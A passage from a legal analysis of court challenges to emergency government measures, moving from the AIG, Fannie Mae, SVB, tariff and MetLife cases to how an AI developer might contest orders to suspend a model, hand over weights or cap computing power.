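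The point about fees answers Wheeler's broadest statement well, that interest is the only payment the law allows. But a judge could permit fees and still reject a demand for four-fifths of a company, since a fee doesn't give the lender control. The banking regulation has a similar weakness, because it forbids the bank to exercise the warrants, whereas the government took voting stock. A law that Congress passed within weeks of the rescue gives the government some further support. It required the Federal Reserve to report any warrants or equity it received for these loans, which suggests Congress knew about the practice, though requiring a report is different from authorizing the practice.

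### Whether AIG's consent mattered

The government also argued that AIG had agreed to the deal. Its directors were independent, had three law firms advising them and could have chosen bankruptcy. The judge in Starr's New York suit had accepted this view, writing that "a choice between a rock and a hard place is still a choice."

Wheeler doubted that the directors had much choice, but he held that this made no difference, because a company's agreement cannot give officials a power that Congress has not given them. He relied on *Suwannee Steamship Company v. United States* (1960), in which a shipowner needed government permission to sell two ships abroad. Officials gave permission on condition that the company pay $20,000. The company paid and then sued. The government argued that it could attach any condition because it could have refused permission. The court disagreed, because the payment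 had nothing to do with whether the sale was in the public interest.

The government's best precedent was *United States v. Edmonston* (1901). A man had paid $2.50 an acre for public land when the legal price was $1.25, and the Supreme Court refused him a refund because he had paid voluntarily. Wheeler distinguished the case because both sides had made an honest mistake about how much the government could charge. In AIG's case, the officials had acted deliberately, and the question was whether they could demand shares at all.

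His conclusion on consent lost its legal force in 2017 along with the rest of his ruling, but that did not overturn the older decisions he relied on. A company that gave in to an unauthorized demand can still cite them. They are less useful to a company that accepted a lawful demand and later regretted the bargain.

### Why the damages were zero

Starr's expert valued the government's stake from AIG's closing share price on 24 September 2008, after the public had learned the main terms. The calculation ran as follows:

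1. The price of $3.31, multiplied by 14.691 billion shares, gave $48.6 billion for all the common stock. This share count treated the government's stake as common shares.
2. The government's 79.9% of that was worth $38.9 billion.
3. A deduction of about 8.9% for certain other securities left $35.4 billion, or $13.16 for each share that the investors held.

On this theory, the same loan without the equity term would have left each share worth about $16.47 (the actual $3.31 plus the lost $13.16). Wheeler instead compared the actual price with what the shares would have been worth if the government had done nothing. He found that AIG would have gone bankrupt within days. Shareholders are paid last in a bankruptcy, so they would most likely have received nothing.

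| Situation | Value of 1,000 AIG shares | Loss caused by the government |
|---|---|---|
| What happened: the loan with the equity term | $3,310 | Depends on the comparison |
| Starr's comparison: the same loan without the equity term | About $16,470 | $13,160 |
| Wheeler's comparison: no loan | $0 | None, because the holder is $3,310 better off |

Good arguments support Wheeler's comparison. The government had no duty to lend, and Starr was asking it to pay for value that its own $85 billion had created. Starr's figure also looks too high. AIG's shares had fallen to $12.14 by the Friday before the rescue, so Starr was in effect claiming that a fair rescue would have made them worth more than they were before Lehman failed.

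The argument for Starr is that the loan was legal and only the demand for shares was not, so a court should remove the demand and leave the loan in place. The ship case supports this, because the government had no right to the $20,000 even though the owner could not have sold its ships without permission. Wheeler based his measure of loss mainly on takings cases, even though he had decided that there was no taking in Starr's case.

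Wheeler was uneasy about the result. He wrote that common sense suggested returning what the government had received for the shares, which he put at $22.7 billion, but that case law bases compensation on the owner's loss rather than the government's gain. Starr had not based its claim on the government's profits either. Wheeler warned that officials who save a company from bankruptcy can impose almost any terms without paying damages. The Federal Reserve (2015) responded the same day that its actions had been "legal, proper and effective", and stressed that the shareholders were not entitled to compensation.

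### Why the claim belonged to AIG

Both sides appealed, and in May 2017 the Federal Circuit ruled only on standing. Direct claims belong to shareholders personally, while derivative claims belong to the company, and shareholders can bring them only on its behalf. AIG was incorporated in Delaware, whose courts distinguish the two by asking who suffered the harm and who would receive the money if the claim succeeded.

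If a company issues new shares for too little, the company is underpaid. Each shareholder's loss follows from the company's loss, so any compensation should go to the company. Starr replied that the government might as well have seized four-fifths of Starr's shares. The judges disagreed because a seizure takes property from a particular owner, while a new issue dilutes all existing shares in the same proportion.

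Delaware law makes an exception when a controlling shareholder causes the company to issue it shares too cheaply, at the expense of minority shareholders. Starr argued that the government controlled AIG because the company could not refuse the loan. The court assumed that the government had that leverage but held that it did not amount to control. An outside lender can offer take-it-or-leave-it terms without owing any duty to the borrower's shareholders.

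The court did let AIG's other shareholders sue directly over a June 2009 share combination, because the government was by then the controlling shareholder. AIG had combined every twenty of its issued shares into one, which left enough unissued shares for the government to convert its whole stake into common stock. The shareholders lost the claim because the evidence showed that AIG's main purpose was to raise its share price and stay on the New York Stock Exchange.

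AIG could have brought the main claim itself. Starr demanded that it sue, but the board refused in January 2013. The government had sold its last shares the month before, so the directors no longer answered to it as an owner, but members of Congress had publicly attacked the idea of a rescued company suing its rescuers. The trial court deferred to the directors' business judgement and dismissed the derivative claims, and Starr did not appeal that decision. After the Federal Circuit's ruling, nobody could still pursue the claim.

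Judge Wallach agreed that Starr should lose but disagreed with the majority's reasoning. He would have held that the Court of Federal Claims could not hear the exaction claim, because section 13(3) does not entitle anyone to money when the Federal Reserve violates it. He also thought Starr had not suffered an individual injury, since every shareholder lost the same proportion. The majority's answer on injury is more convincing, because many people can share a loss and each still suffer it personally.

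But Wallach reasonably complained that the trial court had put off the money question until after a 37-day trial with three Cabinet-level witnesses. A party with a doubtful right to sue should want that right settled before trial. So should the government, because a long trial can expose its internal documents even if it wins.

### Shareholders with a contract of their own

Investors in Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two companies that buy home loans from lenders, did better. The Federal Housing Finance Agency (FHFA) took control of both in 2008 as conservator, or official manager of a troubled company. The Treasury provided capital in return for a fixed dividend. In August 2012, the agency and the Treasury changed the deal to make each company pay the Treasury all its net worth above a set reserve. This ended any prospect of dividends for other shareholders (Orrick, 2026).

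In *Collins v. Yellen* (2021), the Supreme Court rejected some shareholders' argument that the agency had exceeded its powers. The statute allowed the agency to act in its own interests and those of the public, even if that was not best for the companies, and it barred courts from interfering with the lawful use of those powers. The Court agreed with the shareholders that the limits on the President's power to dismiss the agency's director were unconstitutional, but this did not undo the 2012 deal.

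A contract claim survived, in which shareholders argued that the 2012 change broke the implied promise of good faith in their share agreements. That promise prevents one side from using its discretion to defeat what the other could reasonably expect. According to Boies Schiller Flexner's *BSF Novel Theory Delivers $812M Win for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac*, the shareholders' lawyers told the appeals court that *Collins* had confirmed only the agency's authority to make the change, and had not decided whether the change breached shareholders' rights. An official can act within their legal power and still owe money for breaking a contract.

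A jury awarded the shareholders $612.4 million on 14 August 2023 (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, 2025). Interest raised the award to $812 million, and the D.C. Circuit upheld the judgment in July 2026. The full court declined to rehear the case in October, according to Asianet Newsable's *Michael Burry Points To Recent Court Ruling And 2027–28 Ownership Review*.

These shareholders had two advantages over Starr. The contract was with them, so they could sue without relying on the companies' boards. They could also compare the 2012 terms with the earlier ones, under which the companies would have paid the Treasury much less, while Starr had no earlier rescue deal for comparison.

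The former parent of Silicon Valley Bank tried to benefit from an emergency finding rather than challenge it. The bank failed on 10 March 2023, and two days later the government announced a systemic-risk exception that let the FDIC protect deposits above the usual insurance limit. But the FDIC blocked about $2 billion that the parent had on deposit. The parent sued, arguing that the exception required payment, and the FDIC replied that the exception's text authorized no such claim, according to the ABA Banking Journal (2024). A judge later let the parent argue that officials had promised to cover every uninsured depositor, but dismissed its due-process claim, according to the ABA Banking Journal (2025). In May 2025 the parent dropped all but a contract claim, which the two sides fixed at $1.71 billion. On 28 August 2026 the judge found that the parent's liability for mismanagement at the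 bank cancelled out the whole sum, according to Legge's *Court Finds FDIC-R Entitled to Fully Offset SVB Financial Trust's $1.71B Deposit*. In September an appeals court upheld the FDIC's right to make such an offset without filing a claim in the parent's bankruptcy, according to Russ's *2nd Circ. Says FDIC Need Not File Claim To Save SVB Setoff* (2026). Unless the parent wins an appeal against the August ruling, it gets nothing, and no court will have decided whether the exception gave it a right to payment.

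### Who could sue over an AI certification

In the invented case, Larkfield can sue over the order to suspend its model and hand over the weights, but its investors are in Starr's position. If the suspension halves the value of their shares, that loss follows from Larkfield's loss, and Larkfield's directors decide whether to sue. They may prefer not to, perhaps because the government is a large customer. An investor who disagrees can demand in writing that the board sue, but will probably fail in court if independent directors refuse in good faith. Investors would have a stronger direct claim if the government seized their own shares, broke a contract with them, or already controlled Larkfield when it made the company issue cheap stock. Investors can negotiate for more influence before they invest, for example through a seat on the board.

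The cloud provider that rents computers to Larkfield would lose income from a suspension. It generally cannot sue to enforce Larkfield's rights, because courts allow that only when the party suing is closely connected to the owner of the right and something hinders the owner from suing. The provider would instead have to show that the order broke a law protecting its own interests. It would be in a much better position to sue if the Secretary ordered it to shut down Larkfield's servers or hand over weights stored on them, since it could then challenge the order as its target.

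A provider with many government contracts may comply with a government order quickly and quietly, and the weights could be gone before Larkfield hears about it. Larkfield's hosting contract should therefore require the provider to notify Larkfield of any government demand, as far as the law allows, and to give Larkfield time to object.

Customers, such as the hospital that had planned to use the model, face much the same obstacles as the provider. If the order also forbade hospitals to use the model, the hospital could sue over that ban. Customers who cannot sue can still help by giving Larkfield sworn statements about the harm the order causes. A judge may consider those statements when deciding whether to suspend the order.

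### If the developer agrees to the government's terms

Suppose the Secretary offers to lift the suspension early if Larkfield lets the government keep a copy of the weights permanently. Each month of delay costs Larkfield $40 million, so its directors accept. If the statute gives the Secretary no power over the weights, Larkfield can argue, as the shipowner did, that its consent did not give the Secretary that power.

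The government would have two good replies. The first is that custody of the weights might reduce the danger that led to the suspension, whereas the $20,000 had nothing to do with the reason for reviewing the ship sale. A promise to keep the misuse filter switched on would be even easier to defend, and a demand for 10% of Larkfield's shares would be much harder. The second is that the *Suwannee* opinion made an exception for the President's powers in foreign relations, a military commander's powers in the field and comparable situations. Government lawyers would probably say that a dangerous AI model belongs in that category.

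On damages, Larkfield would start from a better position than AIG's shareholders. Without government action, AIG would have collapsed, but Larkfield would have released a product and earned money from it. The government would have to show that it could have lawfully stopped the release anyway, or that the model would have caused losses of its own.

Larkfield might still be unable to recover its lost sales. An illegal exaction claim covers only money or property that the government obtained, and the government did not receive the $40 million a month. Courts do not award damages in ordinary suits under the Administrative Procedure Act. If delay is the main harm, a court order that stops the measure quickly is more useful to a developer than a money claim. A claim over the weights is more promising because the government has something of value. But Larkfield still has its own copy, so a court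 might award only what the government would have paid for a licence.

A developer that feels it has to sign should first ask officials which law authorizes the demand. It should state in writing that it is complying under protest and keep a record of any deadline or threat. Courts have allowed exaction claims from companies that paid without protesting, but a written protest makes it harder for the government to describe the deal as voluntary. The developer should also check the deal for a clause giving up its right to sue. AIG's consent did not prevent Wheeler from finding an illegal exaction, but an express waiver would give the government a separate defence.

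## Arguing that the law does not permit the measure

A company can leave an emergency finding undisputed and argue only that the statute does not permit the government's response. Judges decide for themselves what a statute means, and on this argument a judge can rule for the company without rejecting an official's prediction about danger.

To argue this way, the company's lawyers can assume the danger for the sake of argument and say so in the brief. They should avoid admitting it outright, because the government could quote the admission later when the company asks for a stay.

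### The tariff ruling

In 2025 President Trump declared national emergencies over illegal drugs from Canada, Mexico and China and over trade deficits. He responded to both with tariffs under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977. He set rates of 25% on most Canadian and Mexican goods, 10% on most Chinese goods, and at least 10% on imports from every trading partner. After several increases, the total rate on most Chinese goods reached 145%.

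In *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), the government argued that no court could review the emergency declarations. The Supreme Court did not have to decide that, because it held by six votes to three that the International Emergency Economic Powers Act does not authorize tariffs.

The government relied on two words, "regulate" and "importation", which stand 16 words apart in the Act. Chief Justice Roberts gave several reasons why they were not enough:

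- The Act lists nine things a President may do, such as "block" and "prohibit", and does not mention duties or taxes. When Congress gives a President power over tariffs, it says so and usually sets limits. One trade law caps the rate at 15% and the duration at 150 days.
- Many statutes let an agency "regulate" something, but the government could not name one in which that includes taxing it. The Securities and Exchange Commission regulates share trading, for example, and cannot tax it.
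- The Act also lets the President regulate exports, which the Constitution forbids the government to tax.
- No earlier President had used the Act to impose a tariff.

Justice Kagan also pointed out that the Act applies nine verbs to eleven kinds of dealing in foreign property, which makes 99 possible powers. Apart from the power to "regulate importation", none of them raises money, so she thought it unlikely that this one did.

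Justice Kavanaugh dissented, joined by Justices Thomas and Alito. In a passage quoted in The Daily Signal's *Supreme Court Strikes Down Tariffs Core to Trump Economic Agenda*, he noted that everyone accepted that the Act lets a President ban all imports from a country, and he found it illogical that a President could not take the milder step of charging for them. He also cited President Nixon's 10% import surcharge of 1971, which an appeals court upheld under the same two words in an older law, and Congress's reuse of those words in 1977. Thomas wrote separately that the Constitution lets Congress hand its power over imports to the President, because importing is a privilege rather than a right.

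The majority answered that a tariff differs in kind from a ban because it takes money from American importers for the Treasury. It also thought that one cautious ruling by a specialized court had not settled what the words meant. The distinction between a tariff and a ban works well for a tax, but it would be less useful against an order to halt an AI model, because a halt is a prohibition, which the Act names. The majority also expressly declined to say how far the power to regulate imports extends. A developer therefore cannot assume that reading the statute as the Court did would lead to the same result.

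### Evictions, vaccines and steel mills

In August 2021 the federal Centers for Disease Control and Prevention banned evictions of many tenants in counties where COVID-19 was spreading quickly. It relied on a 1944 law that authorizes regulations "necessary to prevent" the spread of communicable diseases. It reasoned that people who lose their homes often move in with others and may carry the virus with them.

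In *Alabama Association of Realtors v. Department of Health and Human Services* (2021), the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 against the eviction ban imposed by the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The public health law the agency relied on lists examples of permitted measures, such as fumigation, disinfection and the destruction of infected animals. The Court reasoned that these act on the disease itself, whereas an eviction ban affects it only indirectly. It also doubted that Congress had meant to let the agency make a decision with an economic effect of nearly $50 billion. Justice Breyer dissented, arguing that the law permits quarantines, which restrict people more than a limit on evictions does.

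Five months later the Court blocked an Occupational Safety and Health Administration rule that required employers with at least 100 workers to make sure each worker was vaccinated or else wore a mask and took a weekly test. The rule covered 84 million people. The agency relied on a statute meant to ensure "safe and healthful working conditions", which lets it issue emergency standards "necessary" to protect employees from "grave danger".

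In *National Federation of Independent Business v. OSHA* (2022), six justices held that OSHA has power over workplace hazards, not over public health in general. They reasoned that people could also catch COVID-19 at home, at school or at a sports match. OSHA could still protect workers whose jobs exposed them to a special risk, such as researchers handling the virus. The three dissenters replied that people also catch the virus at work, and that the statute does not exclude a danger just because it also exists elsewhere.

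On the same day, the Court voted five to four to allow a vaccination rule for staff at health facilities that receive federal funding. The health secretary already had the power to set conditions on those facilities to protect patients, and had long used it. The two rulings suggest that an emergency order is more likely to survive a court challenge when it resembles what the agency normally does. The Commerce Department routinely restricts exports, but it does not normally decide what research a company may do in its own buildings.

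In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), the government defended an emergency measure without relying on any statute. During the Korean War, President Truman expected a strike to stop steel production and ordered his commerce secretary to seize most of the country's steel mills. Two statutes allowed seizures, but the government admitted that it had not met their conditions, and it called the procedure in one of them, the Defense Production Act, too slow for the crisis. It argued instead that the President's constitutional powers as chief executive and military commander authorized the seizure.

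The Court disagreed, six to three, although nobody doubted that the army needed steel. Five years earlier, Congress had considered letting the government seize businesses to prevent strikes and had rejected the idea. Chief Justice Vinson argued in dissent that a President must be able to keep defence production going until Congress acts, and that Truman had promptly reported the seizure to Congress and promised to follow its decision.

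Justice Jackson's separate opinion became the usual guide to such cases. In his view, a President's power is greatest when Congress has authorized the action, uncertain when Congress has been silent, and weakest when the action conflicts with what Congress wants. A developer should therefore look for votes in which Congress refused to give officials the power they now claim.

Pending bills are weaker evidence that officials lack a power. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July 2026 (Yona, *Bipartisan Bill Seeks 'Kill Switch' for Frontier AI Models After Cyber Incident*). It would let the Department of Homeland Security order developers to slow or shut down frontier models after catastrophic incidents (TechRepublic, *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI*, 2026). A developer could argue that nobody would propose this if officials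 already had the power, but the government could reply that legislators often write bills to clarify existing powers.

### The major questions doctrine

The eviction and vaccine rulings are examples of the major questions doctrine, under which officials who claim a power of great economic or political significance must show that Congress clearly gave it to them. A general phrase is not enough, even if its dictionary meaning covers the measure. In 2023, for example, the Court held that a power to "waive or modify" student-loan rules in an emergency did not let the education secretary cancel $430 billion of debt.

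Only three of the six justices in the tariff majority relied on the major questions doctrine, and they disagreed about its basis. Justice Gorsuch treats it as a rule that protects Congress's constitutional power to make laws, so a judge may have to reject a reading that fits the words well. Justice Barrett considers it part of the ordinary reading of a statute. Her example is a parent who hands a babysitter a credit card and says to make sure the children have fun. If the babysitter takes them to an amusement park for two days, most people would say the trip exceeded the instruction. Gorsuch replied that the trip plainly was fun, but was unauthorized because people acting on someone else's behalf need clear permission for anything extraordinary.

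Chief Justice Roberts was the third justice to rely on the doctrine. Justices Kagan, Sotomayor and Jackson reached the same result without it, and Kagan has criticized it in earlier cases. The three dissenters accept the doctrine but thought the Act was clear enough to satisfy it. They also would not apply it to statutes on foreign affairs.

It is uncertain whether the doctrine applies to national-security powers. Roberts wrote that emergency statutes get no exemption, and a majority had already rejected a similar argument in the student-loan case. But he rejected the foreign-affairs exemption only for tariffs, which the Constitution leaves to Congress in peacetime, and only two other justices joined that part of his opinion. Gorsuch said the doctrine may have less force where the President has constitutional powers of his own, such as command of the armed forces. If Gorsuch and the three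 dissenters took that view in an AI case, the government would need only one more justice to weaken the doctrine there.

A developer's argument should therefore be able to win without the doctrine. It should start with the ordinary meaning of the statute's words, the words around them and the way Congress has written similar powers, because all six justices in the tariff majority agreed on those points. It can then add that any remaining doubt counts against the government.

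The government may also say that an order to one developer is too small to be a major question. The tariffs were expected to cut the federal deficit by $4 trillion, while halting a model might cost its owner a few hundred million dollars. The developer can answer that the Court looked at the breadth of the power the President claimed, and that a power to stop one company's model on these grounds would let the government stop any company's.

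### The June 2026 export order

The export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 raised the question of whether the law permitted them, but they ended before any court answered it. The Commerce Department had told Anthropic it needed a licence to give any foreign national access to the models. Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it switched the models off for everyone.

Sharing controlled technology with a foreigner in the United States counts as an export only if the technology is "released." Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that using a model probably isn't a release, because the user sees only the answers, not the weights or code. The department itself said in 2016 that merely potential access to technology is not a release. The department's best reply would be that a rival can send a model huge numbers of questions and use the answers to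 train a copy, a technique called distillation.

Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) considers the government's authority plausible and suggests another argument for it. The export control rules define technology to include information needed to develop or use a controlled item, so an answer that helps someone build a cyberweapon might itself count as technology. That would justify blocking dangerous answers, but to justify blocking every answer, the government would have to show that the model's safeguards do not work, which the two sides disputed. Rozenshtein also notes that in January the House of Representatives passed a bill to bring remote access under export control, which suggests that its members thought the existing law did not cover it.

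A plainer mismatch was that the letter cited a rule about military-intelligence users from specified countries, including Russia and China, but the order applied to foreigners from every country. The government could instead rely on the other provision it cited, which allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security.

Anthropic negotiated instead of suing. HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) reports that Legion, a legal-technology company with staff in Canada, sued after losing access. Because Congress has barred ordinary review of export controls, a judge could let a debatable reading of "release" stand even if the judge thinks it is wrong. The mismatch over countries might be easier to prove, but the challenger would still have to show that it violated the statute, not just the department's own rule.

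### Pausing a training run

In *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models*, Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues (2024) consider the Defense Production Act, the export rules and the International Emergency Economic Powers Act particularly promising for AI oversight. But they say that a robust system for tracking and licensing frontier models would almost certainly need new legislation.

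Suppose the President declares an emergency over foreign theft of AI models and orders Larkfield to pause a training run at its data centre in Ohio. The government could rely on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which lets the President "prevent or prohibit" the "use" of property in which a foreigner has "any interest".

The government's best argument is that this power, unlike the tariff power, is written in the statute. The phrase "any interest" is also broad. If Larkfield rents its chips from a foreign company, that company has an interest in the chips, and the order prohibits their use.

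Larkfield's best argument comes from the tariff ruling. The majority described the Act's verbs as ways to sanction foreign actors or to control Americans engaged in foreign commerce. An American company training a model on its own computers is neither a foreign actor nor engaged in foreign commerce. If one foreign shareholder or lender were enough to bring a company under the Act, the President could use it to close almost any factory in the country, and a court would expect Congress to grant that power clearly.

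Larkfield's case is strong if it owns its chips and borrowed from American banks, but much weaker if a foreign landlord or cloud company is involved. Before it sues, it should trace every foreign interest in the hardware, the data and the model. The government should do the same before it issues the order, because it may be able to defend a narrower ban on the foreign party's involvement even if a court would reject a complete halt.

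### Capping computing power

Suppose the President limits how much computing power Larkfield may use for training. The statutory language that best supports the government is in the Defense Production Act, which lets the President "allocate materials, services, and facilities" to promote the national defence. The government used this power in the Korean War to ration metals such as aluminium and copper between military and civilian production (Rozenshtein 2026, *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*).

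Government lawyers would say that computing power can be rationed as aluminium once was, and that every rationing scheme limits what some customers receive. The Defense Production Act also lets the President allocate on whatever conditions and to whatever extent he considers necessary or appropriate. That wording helps the government under the tariff ruling. The Court there distinguished an older import law, under which it had upheld licence fees, partly because that law let the President take the action "he deems necessary", language the 1977 Act lacked.

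Larkfield would answer that to allocate something is to distribute it. On that reading, officials would be allocating its computers if they moved them to a military project, but not if they left them idle to slow Larkfield down. Larkfield could add that the government has barely used the power since the Korean War, as former military appeals judge James Baker has documented. And if officials capped every developer, they might be controlling the civilian market in chips. The Act allows that only if the President finds that the material is scarce and essential to defence, and that the government could not otherwise meet its defence needs without seriously disrupting that market.

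Larkfield's reading seems better if a cap's only aim is to slow AI development, because the Act is meant to secure supplies for national defence. But the government could probably defend a cap that freed chips for a defence laboratory that needed them. The power may also have lapsed, since the extension in force in early 2026 ran only through September.

### Taking custody of the weights

The President might instead order Larkfield to hand over its model's weights. The government would rely on the President's power under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act to "direct and compel" a "transfer" of property in which a foreigner has an interest. The government has a good precedent in *Dames & Moore v. Regan* (1981), where the Supreme Court held that the Act let the President order banks to transfer Iranian assets as part of the deal that freed the American hostages in Iran.

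Larkfield would reply that the assets in that case belonged to Iran, and that the government was not taking an American company's property for itself. It could also cite Justice Jackson's point in the tariff case that a 1941 law let the President make foreign-owned property "vest" in the government, which made the government its owner, but that Congress did not copy this language into the 1977 Act. In 2001 Congress added a power to confiscate property, but only during armed hostilities or after an attack, and only from foreigners who took part. It would be odd if the Act's general words already let the government take property from an American company that had not attacked anyone.

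The government could answer that it wants a copy for safekeeping and doesn't claim to own the model. That distinction is fair, but officials with custody of a copy would still have everything they need to run the model. The trial judge in the AIG case held that a power to lend did not include a power to take shares, and Larkfield would argue similarly about a power to direct transfers.

The government could also try the Defense Production Act, which lets the President require companies to accept and perform defence contracts. The government would order a copy of the weights and pay for it. According to Rozenshtein, some agencies believe they can make a company supply a product it does not normally sell, but Baker thinks Congress would have to clearly authorise this. The regulations normally let a company reject an order for an item it does not supply, although the Commerce Department can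 direct otherwise. Larkfield can argue that it does not supply weights if it sells only access to its model, but that argument is much weaker if it has already licensed the weights to another customer.

Larkfield can also point to the history of the Defense Production Act. The original Act included the seizure procedure that Truman's lawyers called too slow, and Congress let that procedure lapse in 1953. A court may therefore be reluctant to find the same power in the parts of the Act that remain.

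Officials who mainly fear theft could order Larkfield to keep the weights in a secure facility that it controls. If a foreigner has an interest in the weights, that order fits the President's power to "regulate" the "holding" of property much better than a demand for a copy does.

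## Attacking the reasoning behind a designation: the MetLife case

A company that cannot show that the law forbids a measure can still argue that the official's reasons for it were unsound. MetLife won with this argument in March 2016, when a federal judge in Washington rescinded its systemic-risk designation without deciding whether the company endangered the economy. The Financial Stability Oversight Council (FSOC) had also designated AIG, the insurer Prudential Financial and the lender GE Capital, but only MetLife sued, according to Paul, Weiss.

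### What the Council had to find

The statute, 12 U.S.C. 5323, lets the Council designate a company because of the harm its "material financial distress" could do or because of its activities. The second ground can apply even to a healthy company, but the Council used only the first against MetLife.

Congress listed ten factors that the Council must consider, including the company's leverage (how much it has borrowed compared with its capital), its reliance on short-term funding, its dealings with other large financial companies and how closely other regulators already supervise it. The Council must also consider "any other risk-related factors" that it "deems appropriate", a phrase that later became central to the dispute over cost.

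The company receives a written explanation of the proposed designation and can ask for a hearing. After a final decision, it has 30 days to sue, either in its home district or in Washington, D.C. The judge may consider only whether the decision was arbitrary and capricious, and must either dismiss the suit or rescind the designation.

In 2012, after inviting public comment, the Council published guidance on how it would apply the statute. It sorted the ten factors into six categories. It would use size, links to other firms and the difficulty of replacing the company's services to judge how much damage the company's distress could do. It would use leverage, the risk of running short of cash and the strength of existing regulation to judge how vulnerable the company was to distress. The Council also defined a threat to financial stability as disruption severe enough "to inflict significant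 damage on the broader economy".

The guidance described several ways a company's financial trouble could spread, and the Council relied on two of them in MetLife's case. Through the exposure channel, firms that have lent to the company or invested in it lose money. Through the asset liquidation channel, the company sells its holdings quickly, which lowers the value of similar assets that others own. Two of MetLife's three winning arguments were based on this guidance.

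### The decision and the dissents

MetLife had more than $900 billion in assets. The Federal Reserve supervised it until 2013, when MetLife sold its bank, and the Council began its review soon afterwards. According to FSOC's *Brief for Appellant* (2016), the review lasted 17 months, and in that time MetLife submitted over 21,000 pages and met officials at least a dozen times. On 18 December 2014 the Council voted nine to one to designate the company, and gave its reasons in a 341-page decision.

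The Council feared a run on MetLife. If the company got into trouble, banks and other institutions could end their short-term deals with it, and policyholders could cash in their policies. Customers could withdraw more than half of the $275 billion that MetLife owed in its general account, including $50 billion with little or no penalty. MetLife might then have to sell bonds and other assets at very low prices. Its failure could also cause losses at money market funds, which many investors treat like bank accounts, and start a wider run like the one that followed the collapse of Lehman Brothers.

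S. Roy Woodall, the Council's independent member with insurance expertise, cast the only vote against designation. He shared some of the concerns about MetLife's activities, but thought the Council should have examined them directly under the second ground instead of presuming a sudden and massive insolvency. Adam Hamm, the nonvoting representative of state insurance commissioners, objected that state regulators could stop policyholders from withdrawing money. The Council thought such a freeze might alarm customers of other insurers. Another insurance specialist on the Council, the nonvoting director of the Federal Insurance Office, raised no concerns.

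Nobody knew exactly what designation would cost, because the Federal Reserve had not yet written its capital rules for designated insurers. MetLife expected to pay billions of dollars. The government said the only immediate effects were supervision, a few requirements such as a plan for winding the company up if it failed, and the need for prior approval of certain acquisitions. But companies changed their behaviour before the rules existed. According to MetLife's *Brief for Appellee* (2016), the company announced in January 2016 that it would separate most of its US retail insurance business, partly because of the designation. General Electric sold most of GE Capital's assets, and the Council later lifted that company's designation.

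### The claim MetLife lost

In *MetLife, Inc. v. Financial Stability Oversight Council*, Judge Rosemary Collyer (2016) first rejected MetLife's argument that the Council had no power to designate it. The statute covers a company only if at least 85% of its revenues or assets are related to financial activities. More than 30% of MetLife's assets and more than 25% of its revenues were foreign. MetLife argued that these did not count as financial, because the definition of financial activities refers to insurance "in any State" and to investments made under state law.

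Collyer held that MetLife's foreign insurers were at least "related to" its financial activities, which was enough under the asset test. The Council had also found a document from 2000, when MetLife wanted a regulatory status reserved for financial groups. In it, MetLife's lawyers told the Federal Reserve that the vast majority of the company's subsidiaries were financial, and they included insurers in Uruguay and Indonesia in their list.

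MetLife changed part of its argument during the lawsuit, and Collyer held that it could not rely on points it had never raised with the Council. A developer should therefore give the agency every objection in writing, including those it expects the agency to reject. The developer should also check whether those objections contradict what it has told regulators or investors about what its model can do.

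MetLife had several other complaints, including that the Council had withheld evidence and ignored alternatives to designation. The court's *Order* (Collyer, 2016) denied MetLife's motion on everything except the three winning points, but the judge's opinion explained that she had not decided these other arguments, so another company can still raise them.

### Departing from guidance without admitting it

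An agency may change its policy if it acknowledges the change and gives good reasons for it. It does not have to prove that the new policy is better, but it must explain more fully if people have relied on the old one. In the leading case, *FCC v. Fox Television Stations* (2009), the broadcasting regulator had for years tolerated a single swear word on live television and then decided to treat it as indecent. The Supreme Court upheld the change because the regulator had acknowledged and explained it.

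In its 2012 guidance, the Council wrote that three of its six categories "seek to assess the vulnerability" of a company to distress. In the MetLife decision, it used all six to estimate how the company's distress would affect others, and said it did not have to assess how likely that distress was. Collyer found that this contradicted the guidance. At the hearing, the Council's lawyer insisted that its position had never changed, then argued that the Council had explained any change. Collyer rejected the second argument because the Council could not have explained a change it denied making.

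On appeal, the government argued in FSOC's *Reply Brief for Appellant* (2016) that the district judge had confused vulnerability with likelihood. The brief's example was an engineer, who can judge a building's vulnerability to earthquakes from its foundations without predicting an earthquake. This is a good answer to a demand that the Council forecast the next financial crisis, but a weaker answer to MetLife's complaint. The engineer assesses whether the building would survive, whereas the Council assumed that MetLife had already failed and asked who else would be harmed.

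The government also argued that assuming distress is the point of a preventive law. AIG's collapse had surprised regulators, and Congress told the Council to arrange supervision for companies that may pose risks "in the event of" their distress. If the Council had to show that distress was likely, it might be unable to act until the company was already in trouble. MetLife replied that if the Council never considers how likely distress is, it can burden a company to prevent something that will not happen. MetLife added that the Federal Reserve expected its new rules to make distress less likely, which would make little sense if nobody could assess a company's weaknesses.

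The government's reading of the statute is plausible, and Collyer did not reject it. She held only that the Council had to follow its guidance or explain why it had not. The Council might have avoided this defeat if it had taken a page to admit the change and explain that the lessons of AIG had prompted it.

Courts sometimes reject a company's claim that an agency departed from its own guidance. In *FDA v. Wages and White Lion Investments* (2025), e-cigarette makers argued that the Food and Drug Administration had told them what evidence to submit and then rejected their applications for lacking something else. The Supreme Court unanimously held that the agency had stayed close enough to its guidance on evidence. A challenger needs to show that the decision clearly contradicts a specific statement in the guidance.

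If the Commerce Department had published guidance promising to test AI models with their safeguards switched on, Larkfield could contrast that promise with the Secretary's reliance on a test of the unfiltered model. The government would then have to show where in the four-page finding the Secretary acknowledged the change and gave a reason for it. If the department had said only that testers "may consider" safeguards, Larkfield's argument would be much weaker.

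### Adding up exposures without estimating losses

Under the guidance, an exposure mattered if it was "significant enough to materially impair" the firms that had lent to MetLife or invested in it. Collyer found that the Council had mostly added up those firms' exposures and assumed that the resulting losses would be grave, and she wrote that "a summary of exposures and assets is not a prediction." The Council repeatedly said that holders of a MetLife product "could sustain losses", without estimating how large the losses might be.

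An invented example shows how far the two figures can differ. An insurer fails while it owes money to three lenders, one of which holds collateral, meaning assets it can sell if the insurer does not pay. Each lender eventually recovers 60% of whatever its collateral does not cover. The loss is therefore:

(gross exposure − collateral) × (1 − recovery rate)

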